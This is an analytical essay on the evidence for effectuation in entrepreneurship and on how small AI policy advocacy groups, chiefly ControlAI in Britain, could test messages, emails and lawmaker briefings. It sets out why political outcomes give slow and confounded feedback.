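Perry and colleagues describe an early study in which four founders and four bankers worked on five problems about risk and return. The founders took the risk as given and tried to control the outcome, while the bankers aimed at a target and avoided situations in which they would carry much personal responsibility. *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) later compared the 27 experts with 37 MBA students. The students tended to "go by the textbook," while the experts paid less attention to predictive information, saw more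 possible markets, and cared more about partnerships and about what they could afford to lose.

The difference between the experts and the MBA students may have little to do with experience as a founder, as Baron (2009) warned in a commentary on the paper. MBA students are in the middle of a course that teaches market research, so they have textbook methods at hand. The experts were probably also older and richer, and a rich person has less to lose by ignoring a forecast. A better comparison group would be people of similar age and wealth who had started several companies and never had a success. If they distrusted predictions just as much, that distrust could hardly explain why the experts did better.

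Sarasvathy can reply that she studied expertise, and that researchers learn about chess by watching masters without also studying weak players. The comparison is only partly convincing. A chess player finds out within hours whether a game went well and plays thousands of them, so she has many chances to drop habits that make her lose. A founder may start five companies in a lifetime and can keep a useless habit through all of them. Sarasvathy and her co-authors admitted in 2016 that researchers had not yet identified what exactly founders practice to become experts.

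She has also questioned whether performance should determine what entrepreneurs learn. She argues that schools teach the scientific method to everyone because its logic is sound, not because it turns pupils into inventors. That may be a good reason to include effectuation in a course, but a group about to spend its only year of funding needs to know whether the method will work better than the alternatives, which can't be inferred from its logic being sound.

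### Measuring effectuation

Researchers need to identify which founders use effectuation before they can test whether it helps. Chandler, DeTienne and colleagues (2009), in *Causation and effectuation processes*, developed a questionnaire and tried it on two samples of entrepreneurs in young firms. The answers about causation went together, so a founder who planned in one respect tended to plan in others. The answers about effectuation fell into four separate groups, which Perry and colleagues list as affordable loss, flexibility, experimentation and advance commitments from partners. Founders who scored high on one didn't reliably score high on the others, and commitments were also associated with causation.

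This weakens any claim about effectuation as a whole. If founders who limit their losses often don't look for partners, an average across the two behaviors doesn't describe either group well. The questionnaire also counted experimentation as part of effectuation, although experiments are central to lean startup. In practice, the two methods may differ less than Sarasvathy's table suggests.

*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) was an early attempt to link effectuation to results. It pooled data on 9,897 new ventures from earlier studies. According to Perry and colleagues, there were 48 of these studies, all published in a single journal between 1985 and 2007. The review reported that ventures tended to do better if their founders had more means, had partners or made use of unexpected events. The principle of affordable loss was negatively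 related to performance, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The earlier researchers were probably not studying effectuation, so Read and colleagues matched variables measured for other purposes to Sarasvathy's principles. For instance, they counted a founder's knowledge and contacts as means. But a founder can have means without starting from them. Someone with 20 years in an industry would score high even if she wrote a 60-page business plan and followed it exactly. The result for means therefore mainly shows that knowledgeable, well-connected founders do better, which a defender of business plans would also expect. The results for partners have a similar weakness, because promising ventures attract partners more easily.

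Another early study, described by Perry and colleagues, comes closer to testing the idea. Researchers asked angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, about imaginary situations and compared their answers with their past results. Those who emphasized control had fewer failed investments than those who emphasized prediction, and no fewer very large successes. This is encouraging, but the study looked at investors choosing companies, not founders building them. The investors also answered after their results were known, so those who had done well may have come to feel more in control because of their success.

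Perry and his co-authors found 29 articles mainly about effectuation, of which only 13 contained data. Most of those data sets had fewer than 90 participants. The literature has since grown to more than 700 articles, but by Sarasvathy's own account, most of this work has shown that people use effectuation in various settings. *The effectiveness of effectuation*, a 2021 meta-analysis, begins by calling the data on how effectuation affects company performance "scattered and controversial."

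### The dispute over the theory

In 2015, Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper assessed effectuation in the Academy of Management Review and mostly concluded that it was not yet a sound theory. They objected that control requires prediction. A driver controls a car only because she can predict where it will go when she turns the wheel. They also thought that effectuation didn't explain why a venture would create anything of value, and that its advocates hadn't defined when a founder should prefer it to another method.

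The objection about control partly applies even to the umbrella example. The umbrella's owner ignores the weather forecast, but she does predict that the umbrella will keep her dry. Sarasvathy's claim would survive this objection if it were stated more carefully, as the claim that founders can replace long, doubtful predictions about a market with short, fairly safe ones about what a partner will do after signing a contract. The critics suggested something similar when they wrote that effectuation might really be about predicting what is close at hand.

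Sarasvathy and her co-authors replied in *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)* that the critics had attacked a straw man. By their count, the critics had overlooked 77 percent of the relevant literature. They also rejected the critics' standard for judging the theory. They thought the critics were asking whether effectuation is true of a stable world, whereas a pragmatist asks whether acting on it makes a useful difference in a world people are still making.

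They also conceded that work on effectuation was incomplete, inconsistent in places and probably hard to apply. In their view, researchers had confused control as a strategy, which means working with what one already controls, with control as a result. Researchers also still needed to specify when founders should plan instead and how to combine the approaches, which a group deciding between four months of study and a round of briefings would want to know.

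Even by the pragmatist standard, learning whether effectuation is useful requires comparing people who use it with similar people who don't. The reply lists 28 empirical studies that the critics had left out. Half of them have samples of fewer than ten, and the reply describes only one, with 93 business students, as a randomized experiment. None resembles the randomized trials of founder training in Italy. A fair trial of effectuation would teach some new founders to collect commitments and others to test hypotheses. It would also have to record how much money and time each founder lost, because Sarasvathy promises that founders who fail will lose less, and data on revenues and closures wouldn't show whether they did.

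## What an advocacy group can test cheaply

A nonprofit that provides a service can test its plans almost as a business does. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Ma and Murray described how the Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights of Los Angeles looked for services its community would pay for. It wrote flyers for 14 services it didn't yet offer and asked people about them in more than 100 interviews. Ten of the 14 attracted too little demand or needed much more work. The interviews also led the coalition to consider a class for the written driving test. It tried a single three-hour session with 60 people before designing anything longer, and nearly 90 percent then passed a mock exam.

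Ma and Murray wanted more nonprofits to work this way and summed up their advice as "Plan your tests and test your plans." This is easy when the people interviewed will also use and pay for the service. A group that wants a law on AI has no such customers. It can test smaller guesses along the way, but the quickest tests measure the things least closely connected to passing the law. The times in the table are rough estimates for a small group.

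| What the group tests | Main cost | Time to an answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a message | About $2.50 per survey respondent | Days | Whether anyone will act on the message |
| Emails to supporters or legislators' offices | A few hours of work | Days or weeks | Whether a reply will lead to support |
| Script for a briefing | Two people's time for each meeting | Months | Whether the script or the listener made the difference |
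| Request for a legislator's signature | About two briefings per signature | Months | Whether the legislator will vote for a law |
| Request to sponsor a bill or amendment | Many briefings, plus legal drafting | A year or more | Whether it will pass, and whether the group was needed |

### Wording

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found that experienced campaigners are bad at guessing which messages will persuade people (*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, 2024). They collected 172 short texts that campaigners had used on 21 issues, including legalizing marijuana and border security. They randomly assigned 23,167 people to read texts on three of the issues or none, then compared the groups' opinions to estimate how persuasive each text was.

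The researchers then asked 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations to predict the results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91 percent of them were directly involved in developing messages. The group's predictions were barely better than chance, and no better than the public's once the researchers allowed for the public's tendency to expect large effects. Neither long experience nor expertise in an issue helped.

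A smaller study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, did find that academics and practitioners forecast more accurately than laypeople. It asked 1,034 people from these three groups to predict how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. All three groups overestimated the effects. The study of 172 messages should count for more, because seven messages on one subject are a small test of forecasting skill, but that skill may well vary by subject.

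Campaigners who can't guess which message is best may gain by testing several. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that US campaigns had paid for in 2018 and 2020. The company Swayable had shown 617 video ads to more than 500,000 people online, with an unrelated public service video for comparison. In the 2020 races below the presidential level, the average ad changed people's immediate voting intentions by 1.2 percentage points, and ads that changed them by about 0.7 or 1.7 points were common. The researchers also coded each ad's tone, messenger, emotional appeals and many other features. None of these reliably predicted an ad's effect on vote choice from one set of elections to the next.

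Small differences between ads matter when a campaign shows an ad to millions of people. In the researchers' simulations, producing an ad cost $15,000, testing it cost $2.50 per viewer, and untested advertising won one vote for every $200. Campaigns did best when they spent 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on tests. With a $1 million budget, testing added about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 a campaign would have won without it. With $5 million, it added about 15,200 to 25,000.

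These gains depend on the ads that do best in a survey also doing best on television. The researchers say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, but the team analyzed every eligible experiment in the company's archive, so neither the company nor its clients could hide the failures.

A three-person AI policy group would gain far less from message testing than a Senate campaign would. It could test a few written messages for several thousand dollars, but the samples at that price may be too small to distinguish a good message from an average one. Even if the group found the best message, it couldn't afford to show it to millions of people.

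The public may also need little persuading about AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) cites a British poll that her employer, ControlAI, ran with YouGov, in which 87 percent of people supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. A new slogan that raised this to 89 percent would change little, because most of these people have presumably never written to a legislator about AI. A more useful experiment would show people different arguments at random and count how many write to a legislator after seeing each one.

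### Emails

Some advocacy groups already test whether people will act. SumOfUs, which organizes online petitions against corporate misconduct, had more than five million members when Ma and Murray wrote about it. Its campaign director told Mobilisation Lab, a Greenpeace project on campaigning, that staff sent a short draft email to a very small part of the list before starting a campaign. The group tested dozens of campaigns a week and shelved more than 80 percent of them because too few members responded. At Environment America, a federation of state advocacy groups, a few canvassers tried out several pitches on doorsteps and recorded how many people listened, how many gave money and how much. Hundreds of staff then learned the best pitch.

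A new group has no list of members, but it can test its emails to legislators. It could send one version to a random half of the offices and another to the rest, then count how many offices agree to meet. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports a randomized experiment in which a political organization tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members who had donated to campaigns. The donations made it easier to get access. An AI policy group with no donors may therefore get few replies to a good email, and could waste weeks rewriting it.

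García Martínez learned from the replies to her own emails, without randomizing anything. She first approached British parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to parliamentarians regardless of their known interests, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She also wrote repeatedly to those who didn't answer. None replied angrily, and some thanked her. This may reassure groups that worry about annoying parliamentarians with follow-ups, although an annoyed office may simply not reply.

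### Briefings

A group gets fewer chances to test what it says in the meeting. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, about eight a month. At that rate, randomly assigning one of two scripts to each briefing, with 40 briefings per script, would have taken ten months. By then, the news about AI would have changed and some listeners would have heard about the campaign from colleagues.

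She learned by watching people instead. Her rule of thumb was to keep 80 percent of the pitch the same and use the rest to try new arguments and examples. When she said AI could cause human extinction, listeners asked her to prove it. Showing them the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads had said so, and letting them read the names, worked better. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that she brought up practical next steps earlier.

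The experiments on wording are a reason to distrust such impressions. García Martínez had the advantage of seeing each listener's reaction at once, whereas a consultant who writes a leaflet may never learn whether it worked. But she warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. She therefore ignored praise and looked for actions that required some commitment, such as signing a statement, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event.

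Legislators may value a briefing and still not change their position. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures. Using two public measures of legislators' positions, they found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise influenced those positions. An experiment with too few legislators can miss a modest effect, and three lobbyists can't represent the whole profession. Even so, a group shouldn't assume that a well-informed briefing wins votes.

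ControlAI seems to have had much more success, since about half of the parliamentarians it briefed signed its statement. The two results may not conflict. Many of those parliamentarians had never thought about extinction from AI, so they had no settled position to defend. They had also agreed to meet, which suggests some sympathy or at least curiosity, and signing a statement requires little commitment.

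### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began its parliamentary outreach with no contacts in Parliament and had about three people working on it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza (2026) co-wrote, describes the campaign as a funnel. Staff contact a parliamentarian, give a briefing and ask for a signature on a statement. They hope signatories will then speak publicly and act in Parliament. The statement cites the warning about extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

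The several parliamentarians and aides to whom the staff showed the statement all told them, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." ControlAI kept the word, and by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures. García Martínez concluded that a group should change minor things on limited evidence but demand much more before giving up a message it cares about deeply.

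She was right that the advice was a poor forecast. But the signatures don't show that keeping the word was the best choice, because nobody offered a milder statement to a similar group of parliamentarians. It might have won 200 signatures that meant less. A rule that shields a group's favorite ideas from early criticism can also keep the group from finding its mistakes.

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and each new signature took less work.

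The share of people who signed also rose. By May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, one in three had signed. A year later, after more than 160 meetings, the share for the whole campaign was about 48.5 percent. If the two figures are comparable, about 23 of the first 70 people signed, and about 55 of the next 90, or roughly 60 percent.

A founder could easily give the new pitch too much credit for that improvement. García Martínez mentions several other causes, including introductions from colleagues, sexualized deepfakes in the news and the visible speed of AI progress. A parliamentarian sent by a trusted colleague is probably easier to convince, whatever the pitch.

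Briefings also can't account for all the signatures. The 48.5 percent rate covers only people who hadn't already given their support when they met the staff. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most about 78 signatures, which leaves about 47 people who signed before a meeting or without one. Constituents' emails perhaps account for five to ten of these. Many of the others may have followed their colleagues, which would fit García Martínez's account of how support spread, or already been worried about AI.

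The campaign had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 125 would have taken a similar stance without it. ControlAI could have created one at almost no cost. Andrea says the group set out to contact every lawmaker in Britain, and with a staff of three it had to leave most of them until later. If the staff had chosen the order at random, they could have compared the lawmakers they had contacted with those still waiting. Some of those waiting would have heard about the campaign from colleagues, so the comparison would have understated its effect, but it would have given the group a lower bound it could trust.

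Some supporters did more than sign. In December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that dealt with the subject. On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from several parties proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what could cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

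Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment. About 46 members of the House of Commons had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so no more than about a quarter of those signatories had co-sponsored it. Others might have done so if asked. The House had not yet considered the amendment in early May, and an MP can propose one without any prospect of winning the vote.

If the House did adopt it, ControlAI would still struggle to show that its work was the reason. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few studies link lobbying to the final outcomes of bills, partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on which bill. They studied Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where interest groups' positions are on record.

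ControlAI has since taken its method abroad. By May 2026, one employee had met 100 lawmakers in Canada in about nine months, and the Canadian Parliament had held several hearings on superintelligence. The hearings suggest that the British results didn't depend on one team's charm or on how Westminster works. ControlAI also reports that it has helped citizens in the United States send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials, though this figure mainly measures the group's activity.

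### Eight other campaigns

In their evaluation, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judge it one of the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this as a conflict of interest and invite criticism. ControlAI supplied some of the figures and commented on a draft.

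Two of the eight campaigns recruited local councillors or voters, so they are weak evidence of how fast a group can win over members of a national parliament. The table shows the four campaigns that are easiest to compare with ControlAI. The monthly rates are calculated from the evaluation's figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
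| ControlAI, AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 3.7 | about 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, EU referendum | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 7.3 | about 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | 1.4 | about 0.5–2, informal |
| The Big Ask, climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | about 10–20 |

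ControlAI's place in this list depends on the start date and on which legislators are counted. The evaluators count from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that her team began asking for signatures in September. Counting from September lowers the rate to about 6.3 a month, behind the People's Pledge. ControlAI's total also includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Counting only its 46 or so MPs gives about three a month, the same rate as Zero Hour's 192 MPs over five and a half years and less than half that of the People's Pledge.

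The evaluators can fairly reply that ControlAI had a much harder task. The People's Pledge began when 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, only one serving legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The evaluators also set a high standard by comparing ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it is impressive that three people with no contacts kept pace.

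An advocacy group can collect signatures quickly without changing the law. Friends of the Earth's campaign, The Big Ask, got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which takes an MP very little effort. But around 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations joined the coalition. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law two years later. The MPs' signatures probably reflected pressure from the letters and the coalition more than they caused the law.

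### When the number replaces the goal

Staff who report a number every month will look for ways to raise it. At first this does no harm, because the easiest ways also serve the goal. Once those run out, staff may turn to actions that raise only the number. For example, a petition group that counts its total audience can always add names with an amusing petition whose signers never open another email.

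SumOfUs dealt with this by no longer relying on total audience size and instead tracking Members Returning for Action, which shows whether people take further action after joining. An amusing petition no longer looks like a success if the people who sign it never do anything else.

The new measure is better, but it still counts what members do rather than what companies do. Suppose 10 percent of the members in a test sign a petition against a hated company that will ignore it, and 2 percent sign one about an obscure supply contract that the company would gladly drop. A group that followed its email test would run the wrong campaign. SumOfUs said it also weighed other factors, which is sensible because a group has to judge separately which companies might give way.

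ControlAI's count of signatures has similar weaknesses. The 32 signatories in the devolved legislatures can't vote on a bill at Westminster. They may influence their parties, but the total would grow just as fast if ControlAI briefed only members of those legislatures. ControlAI could most easily collect more names by weakening the statement, but it has refused to remove the word "extinction".

Most of the signatories also have little control over what the government does. The evaluators counted 314 meetings about AI at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and ControlAI attended none of them. Industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The evaluators note that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament, and it did brief the prime minister's office. But ControlAI could keep gaining signatures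 while the ministers who decide which bills go forward hear mostly from companies.

Ma and Murray were enthusiastic about lean methods but conceded that they work best on separate programs and processes. In their view, quick tests can't serve as an overall strategy or settle whether a group's theory of change is right. ControlAI's theory is that lawmakers must first share an awareness of the danger, and that laws will follow. ControlAI can spread that awareness faster by improving its emails and briefings, but doing so can't show whether laws will follow.

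A group can still prepare for a vote that might show whether signing its statement means support. Before an amendment like NC12 comes to a vote, the group's staff can write down how many of the MPs who signed they expect to vote for it, just as the gas seller set her pass mark before lending out the stoves. If they expect 30 of the 46 signatories to vote for it and only 12 do, they will have good reason to stop treating a signature as a promise of support.

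## How quickly and clearly politics answers

A founder can check a forecast against sales every month, but an advocacy group that forecasts how its signatories will vote may wait years for the vote and may then be unable to explain the result.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. As *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarizes it, people in a *kind* environment get accurate and reliable feedback on their performance, while in a *wicked* one the feedback is missing or biased. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting, where a meteorologist who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether she was right. *Kind and Wicked* (2024) explains that "kind" only means that people have a clear way to measure progress, so the term applies even though her work isn't easy.

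*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, by Hogarth and his co-authors, adds that even quick and accurate feedback misleads people if the setting in which they acquire information differs from the setting in which they use it. The software engineer Marc Brooker's essay *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019) draws on the paper.

Politics is a wicked environment for at least five reasons. Results are few and come late, and other events also affect them. Opponents react to whatever a group does, and conditions may change before the group can use what it has learned. Solving one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

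### Years of waiting

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied what usually happens in lobbying, rather than the famous fights that shape much of what people believe about it. They chose organizations from federal disclosure reports, giving the most active lobbyists the best chance of selection, and asked someone at each one which federal issue they had most recently dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade relations with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years.

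| Change in policy | Issues, after two years | Issues, after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 58 |
| Modest | 13 | 13 |
| Significant | 17 | 27 |

Most groups that wanted change were therefore still waiting after four years, and many had started lobbying long before the study began. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying lasted at least six years. For example, farm groups that wanted to sell food to Cuba had their bill reintroduced in every Congress from 2001, but it never came close to passing.

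A campaign can go years without significant progress and still succeed, so an evaluation partway through can mistake it for a failure. Magee (2019), in *A Little Opposition is a Good Thing*, recounts how environmentalists spent seven years trying to reduce the sulfur in gasoline, with little progress until the Clinton administration ordered a 90 percent cut in its last year.

Passing a law doesn't end the wait either. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two bills on outside scrutiny of AI that California's governor recently signed. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and sets a date of 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. A group that had campaigned for outside audits would know in 2026 that it had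 won, but would have to wait until at least 2028 to see whether audits changed what companies do.

A victory may also not last. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department limited the land that mines could use for processing ore, and President Bush's appointees reversed the decision after 2001. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, returns to the issues that Baumgartner and his co-authors first studied and examines whether the victories have lasted.

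### Money leaves little trace

Baumgartner and colleagues found that money and other resources barely predicted whether a lobbying campaign succeeded. They compared each advocate's success with its campaign contributions, lobbying budget, membership, assets and number of former officials on its payroll. None of the correlations exceeded 0.08, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in outcomes. When they compared rival sides on the same issue, the side with more of a given resource got its way between 45 and 56 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

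They don't conclude that money is useless. Wealthy groups often attract wealthy opponents and often share a side with poor groups, so rich and poor win or lose together. Existing law also reflects wealthy groups' past victories. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. On those, well-funded defenders of existing policy kept it in six of seven cases, and well-funded challengers changed it in five of twelve.

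In a statistical model that held other factors constant, a challenger's chance of changing policy within two years also rose with its resources relative to its opponents, from 17 percent at the 20th percentile to 32 percent at the 80th. After four years, the researchers found no significant effect for challengers.

Other work suggests that some groups have more influence than the average group. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small top tier of interest groups influences which policies the government adopts, even though total spending on the two sides cancels out. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, later wrote that businesses can get their way when nobody opposes them or when their opponents can't contest every issue. AI companies may be in that position on technical questions that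 only a few small groups follow.

The weak correlations matter even to a group with no money to spend. If the effect of large differences in resources is hard to see across 98 issues, a three-person group can't expect to see the effect of a better briefing in the outcomes of the two or three issues it works on.

### How many attempts a lesson takes

Suppose a group wants to find out whether a new approach works better than its old one. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates of the two approaches and p̄ their average. If the group uses each approach equally often, the number of attempts it needs for each one is

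n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many attempts to detect. The table uses the formula for three steps in a campaign. The rates for emails and bills are invented, and the first rate for briefings is ControlAI's.

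| Improvement | Attempts needed per approach | Time to test both |
|---|---|---|
| Email clicks rise from 2% to 2.5% | about 13,800 recipients | Days, with a list of 27,600 people |
| Briefings that win support rise from 48.5% to 60% | about 290 meetings | Six years, at eight meetings a month |
| A bill's chance of passing rises from 5% to 10% | about 435 bills | 87 years, at ten bills a year |

The group can learn about its emails this week, but it can't find out by experiment which strategy is better at passing laws, even if one doubles a bill's chances. That comparison would need 870 bills, about nine times the 98 issues in the largest study of its kind.

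A group doesn't have to meet a researcher's standard of proof before it acts, and founders rarely do. But a lower standard helps only a little. Suppose a group thinks its strategy is equally likely to give each bill a 5 percent or a 10 percent chance of passing, and all ten bills it backs fail. That would happen about 60 percent of the time if the chance were 5 percent and 35 percent of the time if it were 10 percent, so the group's confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50 percent to 37 percent. If one of the ten bills passes, its confidence should rise only to 55 percent. In either case, the group would have learned little about its strategy after perhaps several years of work.

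Startups have this problem too, since a founder starts only a few companies in her life. But she can divide her goal into many small sales. Passing a law is harder to divide, because a bill that falls one vote short usually changes nothing. This may be one reason Baumgartner and his co-authors counted twice as many significant policy changes as modest ones after four years.

### Opponents react

A company that doesn't want an audit law may hire a lobbyist to block it, and it can study what the law's supporters did last time. A family that doesn't want bottled gas just doesn't buy it, and has no reason to hire a lobbyist to keep other families from buying it.

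Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt's *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) argues that advocacy tactics can lose their effect as other groups adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that a cause had mass support, but it became nearly useless when everybody did it. In the 1970s, public interest groups won influence through carefully chosen lawsuits, until their targets set up their own organizations and learned to fight back. A tactic can therefore pass a fair test and later fail because its success led allies to copy it and opponents to prepare for it.

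Opposition is also hard to interpret as feedback. A sudden lobbying campaign against a group's bill may mean that the group has offended people it could have won over, or that the bill finally has a chance. Magee takes the more hopeful view, citing a finding by Baumgartner and his co-authors that campaigns without organized opposition tend to fail. His example is postal reform. Few officials disagreed that the US Postal Service needed it, but Congress failed to act session after session because there was too little argument to attract attention.

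The finding doesn't show that provoking opponents helps, because a bill's good prospects may attract the opposition. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that people may defend existing policy only once a challenge to it has a real chance of success. In that case, a group that picked a fight over a hopeless bill would make enemies and gain nothing else.

### Lessons expire

Political conditions can change even without a clever move by an opponent. Teles and Schmitt give the example of the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which passed when American parties were weak, congressional committees were strong and coalitions across party lines were common. An advocate who learned how to pass a law from that victory would have formed habits that made little sense by 2011, when the parties were polarized and highly disciplined. Her lesson was correct for the conditions in which she learned it, but she had to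 use it under different ones, which is the mismatch in Hogarth's later paper.

The longer a comparison takes, the less its result may apply to current conditions. A group that finished a six-year comparison of two briefing scripts this month would have begun it in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. If it had chosen the script for each meeting at random, the changing news would have affected both scripts about equally, so the comparison would still be fair. But the group would know only which script had worked better on average over six years, and most of its meetings would have been with people who had heard much less about AI than legislators have now.

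### The autumn of 2026

Confounding would be a problem even if results came quickly. In September 2026 they came very quickly, but so many things had happened at once that almost anyone could claim to have caused the results.

The Hugging Face break-in in July had already alarmed Congress, and Senator Josh Hawley was planning to investigate OpenAI's part in it. On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the company was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements and wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities." LaCasse adds that OpenAI emailed several congressional offices the same day, urging them to pass safety legislation. California had just enacted its two new laws, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right were pressing the White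 House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security.

A legislator who backed a bill might have been responding to a small group's briefing, to the news or to OpenAI's lobbying. The last possibility is especially awkward for the group, because a legislator who supports rules at OpenAI's request may prefer a different kind of rule from the one the group wants.

Comparing the offices the group briefed with similar offices it didn't contact would help separate the effect of the briefings from that of other events. Suppose that between August and October, support for a bill rose from 20 to 40 percent among the briefed offices and from 5 to 20 percent among the others. If the events of September moved both sets of offices equally, they account for 15 points of the rise among the briefed offices, and the briefings for about 5. If the group looked only at the offices it had briefed, it would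 attribute all 20 points to the briefings.

Even the smaller figure depends on that assumption. The group may have briefed the offices most open to its argument, which would also have responded most strongly to the news. The other offices may have heard from different advocates, which would make the group's effect look too small. The group could avoid favoring sympathetic offices by briefing them in random order, as ControlAI could have done, but it would have to start before the news breaks.

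The White House can similarly affect how successful a group appears. Baumgartner and colleagues found significant policy change within two years on only one of the 18 issues where the administration defended existing policy, but on seven of the 12 where it pushed for change. Some of this difference may arise because presidents are good at choosing issues they can win. A group that passes a law soon after the president endorses it should still be cautious about crediting its own tactics.

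### Judging the advocate

Teles and Schmitt concluded from these difficulties that funders should stop evaluating single campaigns. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Both had years of preparation, broad coalitions and a lot of money. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They wrote that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". A funder who studied only the results would have copied the health campaign and avoided the climate campaign's methods.

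They also distrusted milestones. A group can win a state ballot measure for reasons specific to that state. A modest reform can persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, while exhausting the volunteers who would have pushed for more. A funder who pays for milestones may therefore reward a group for moving away from its goal.

Teles and Schmitt advised funders to judge the advocates instead, by what they called strategic capacity: the ability to notice political changes, understand the opposition and adapt. A funder would look at whether an organization has changed its tactics when they stopped working, whether it finds and keeps good information and talented people, and whether others in its field trust it. They also recommended spreading money across many organizations and approaches, accepting that most would fail, and judging the whole collection over as long a period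 as possible.

Teles later compared political success to Russian roulette played with a 20,000-chamber gun by someone hoping it will fire. In the interview, which the consultancy Firetail published as *A shield not a sword*, he said that chance mostly decides when the gun fires, but that an advocate who hasn't loaded a bullet will miss the moment. In September 2026, a group could act within days only if it had a finished bill and a few trusted contacts, however many signatures it had collected earlier.

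This is good advice about what to build, but less useful for deciding whom to fund. Teles and Schmitt want experienced people to evaluate organizations using trained judgment, but these people gained their experience in a wicked environment. They may have watched dozens of campaigns without ever finding out which ones made a difference. The campaign professionals who could barely predict which messages would persuade the public had plenty of experience too. Judging an organization is a different task, and a funder can observe some things directly, such as whether staff corrected a mistake. But she still needs a way to find out when her judgments are wrong.

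Other evaluators rejected the idea that advocacy needs judgment more than method. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argued from its authors' experience that evaluators could be more rigorous than Teles and Schmitt suggested. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy*, a case study of a program that supports business advocacy in Tanzania, argues that advocacy is no harder to evaluate than other development work if evaluators first define clearly what they are looking for.

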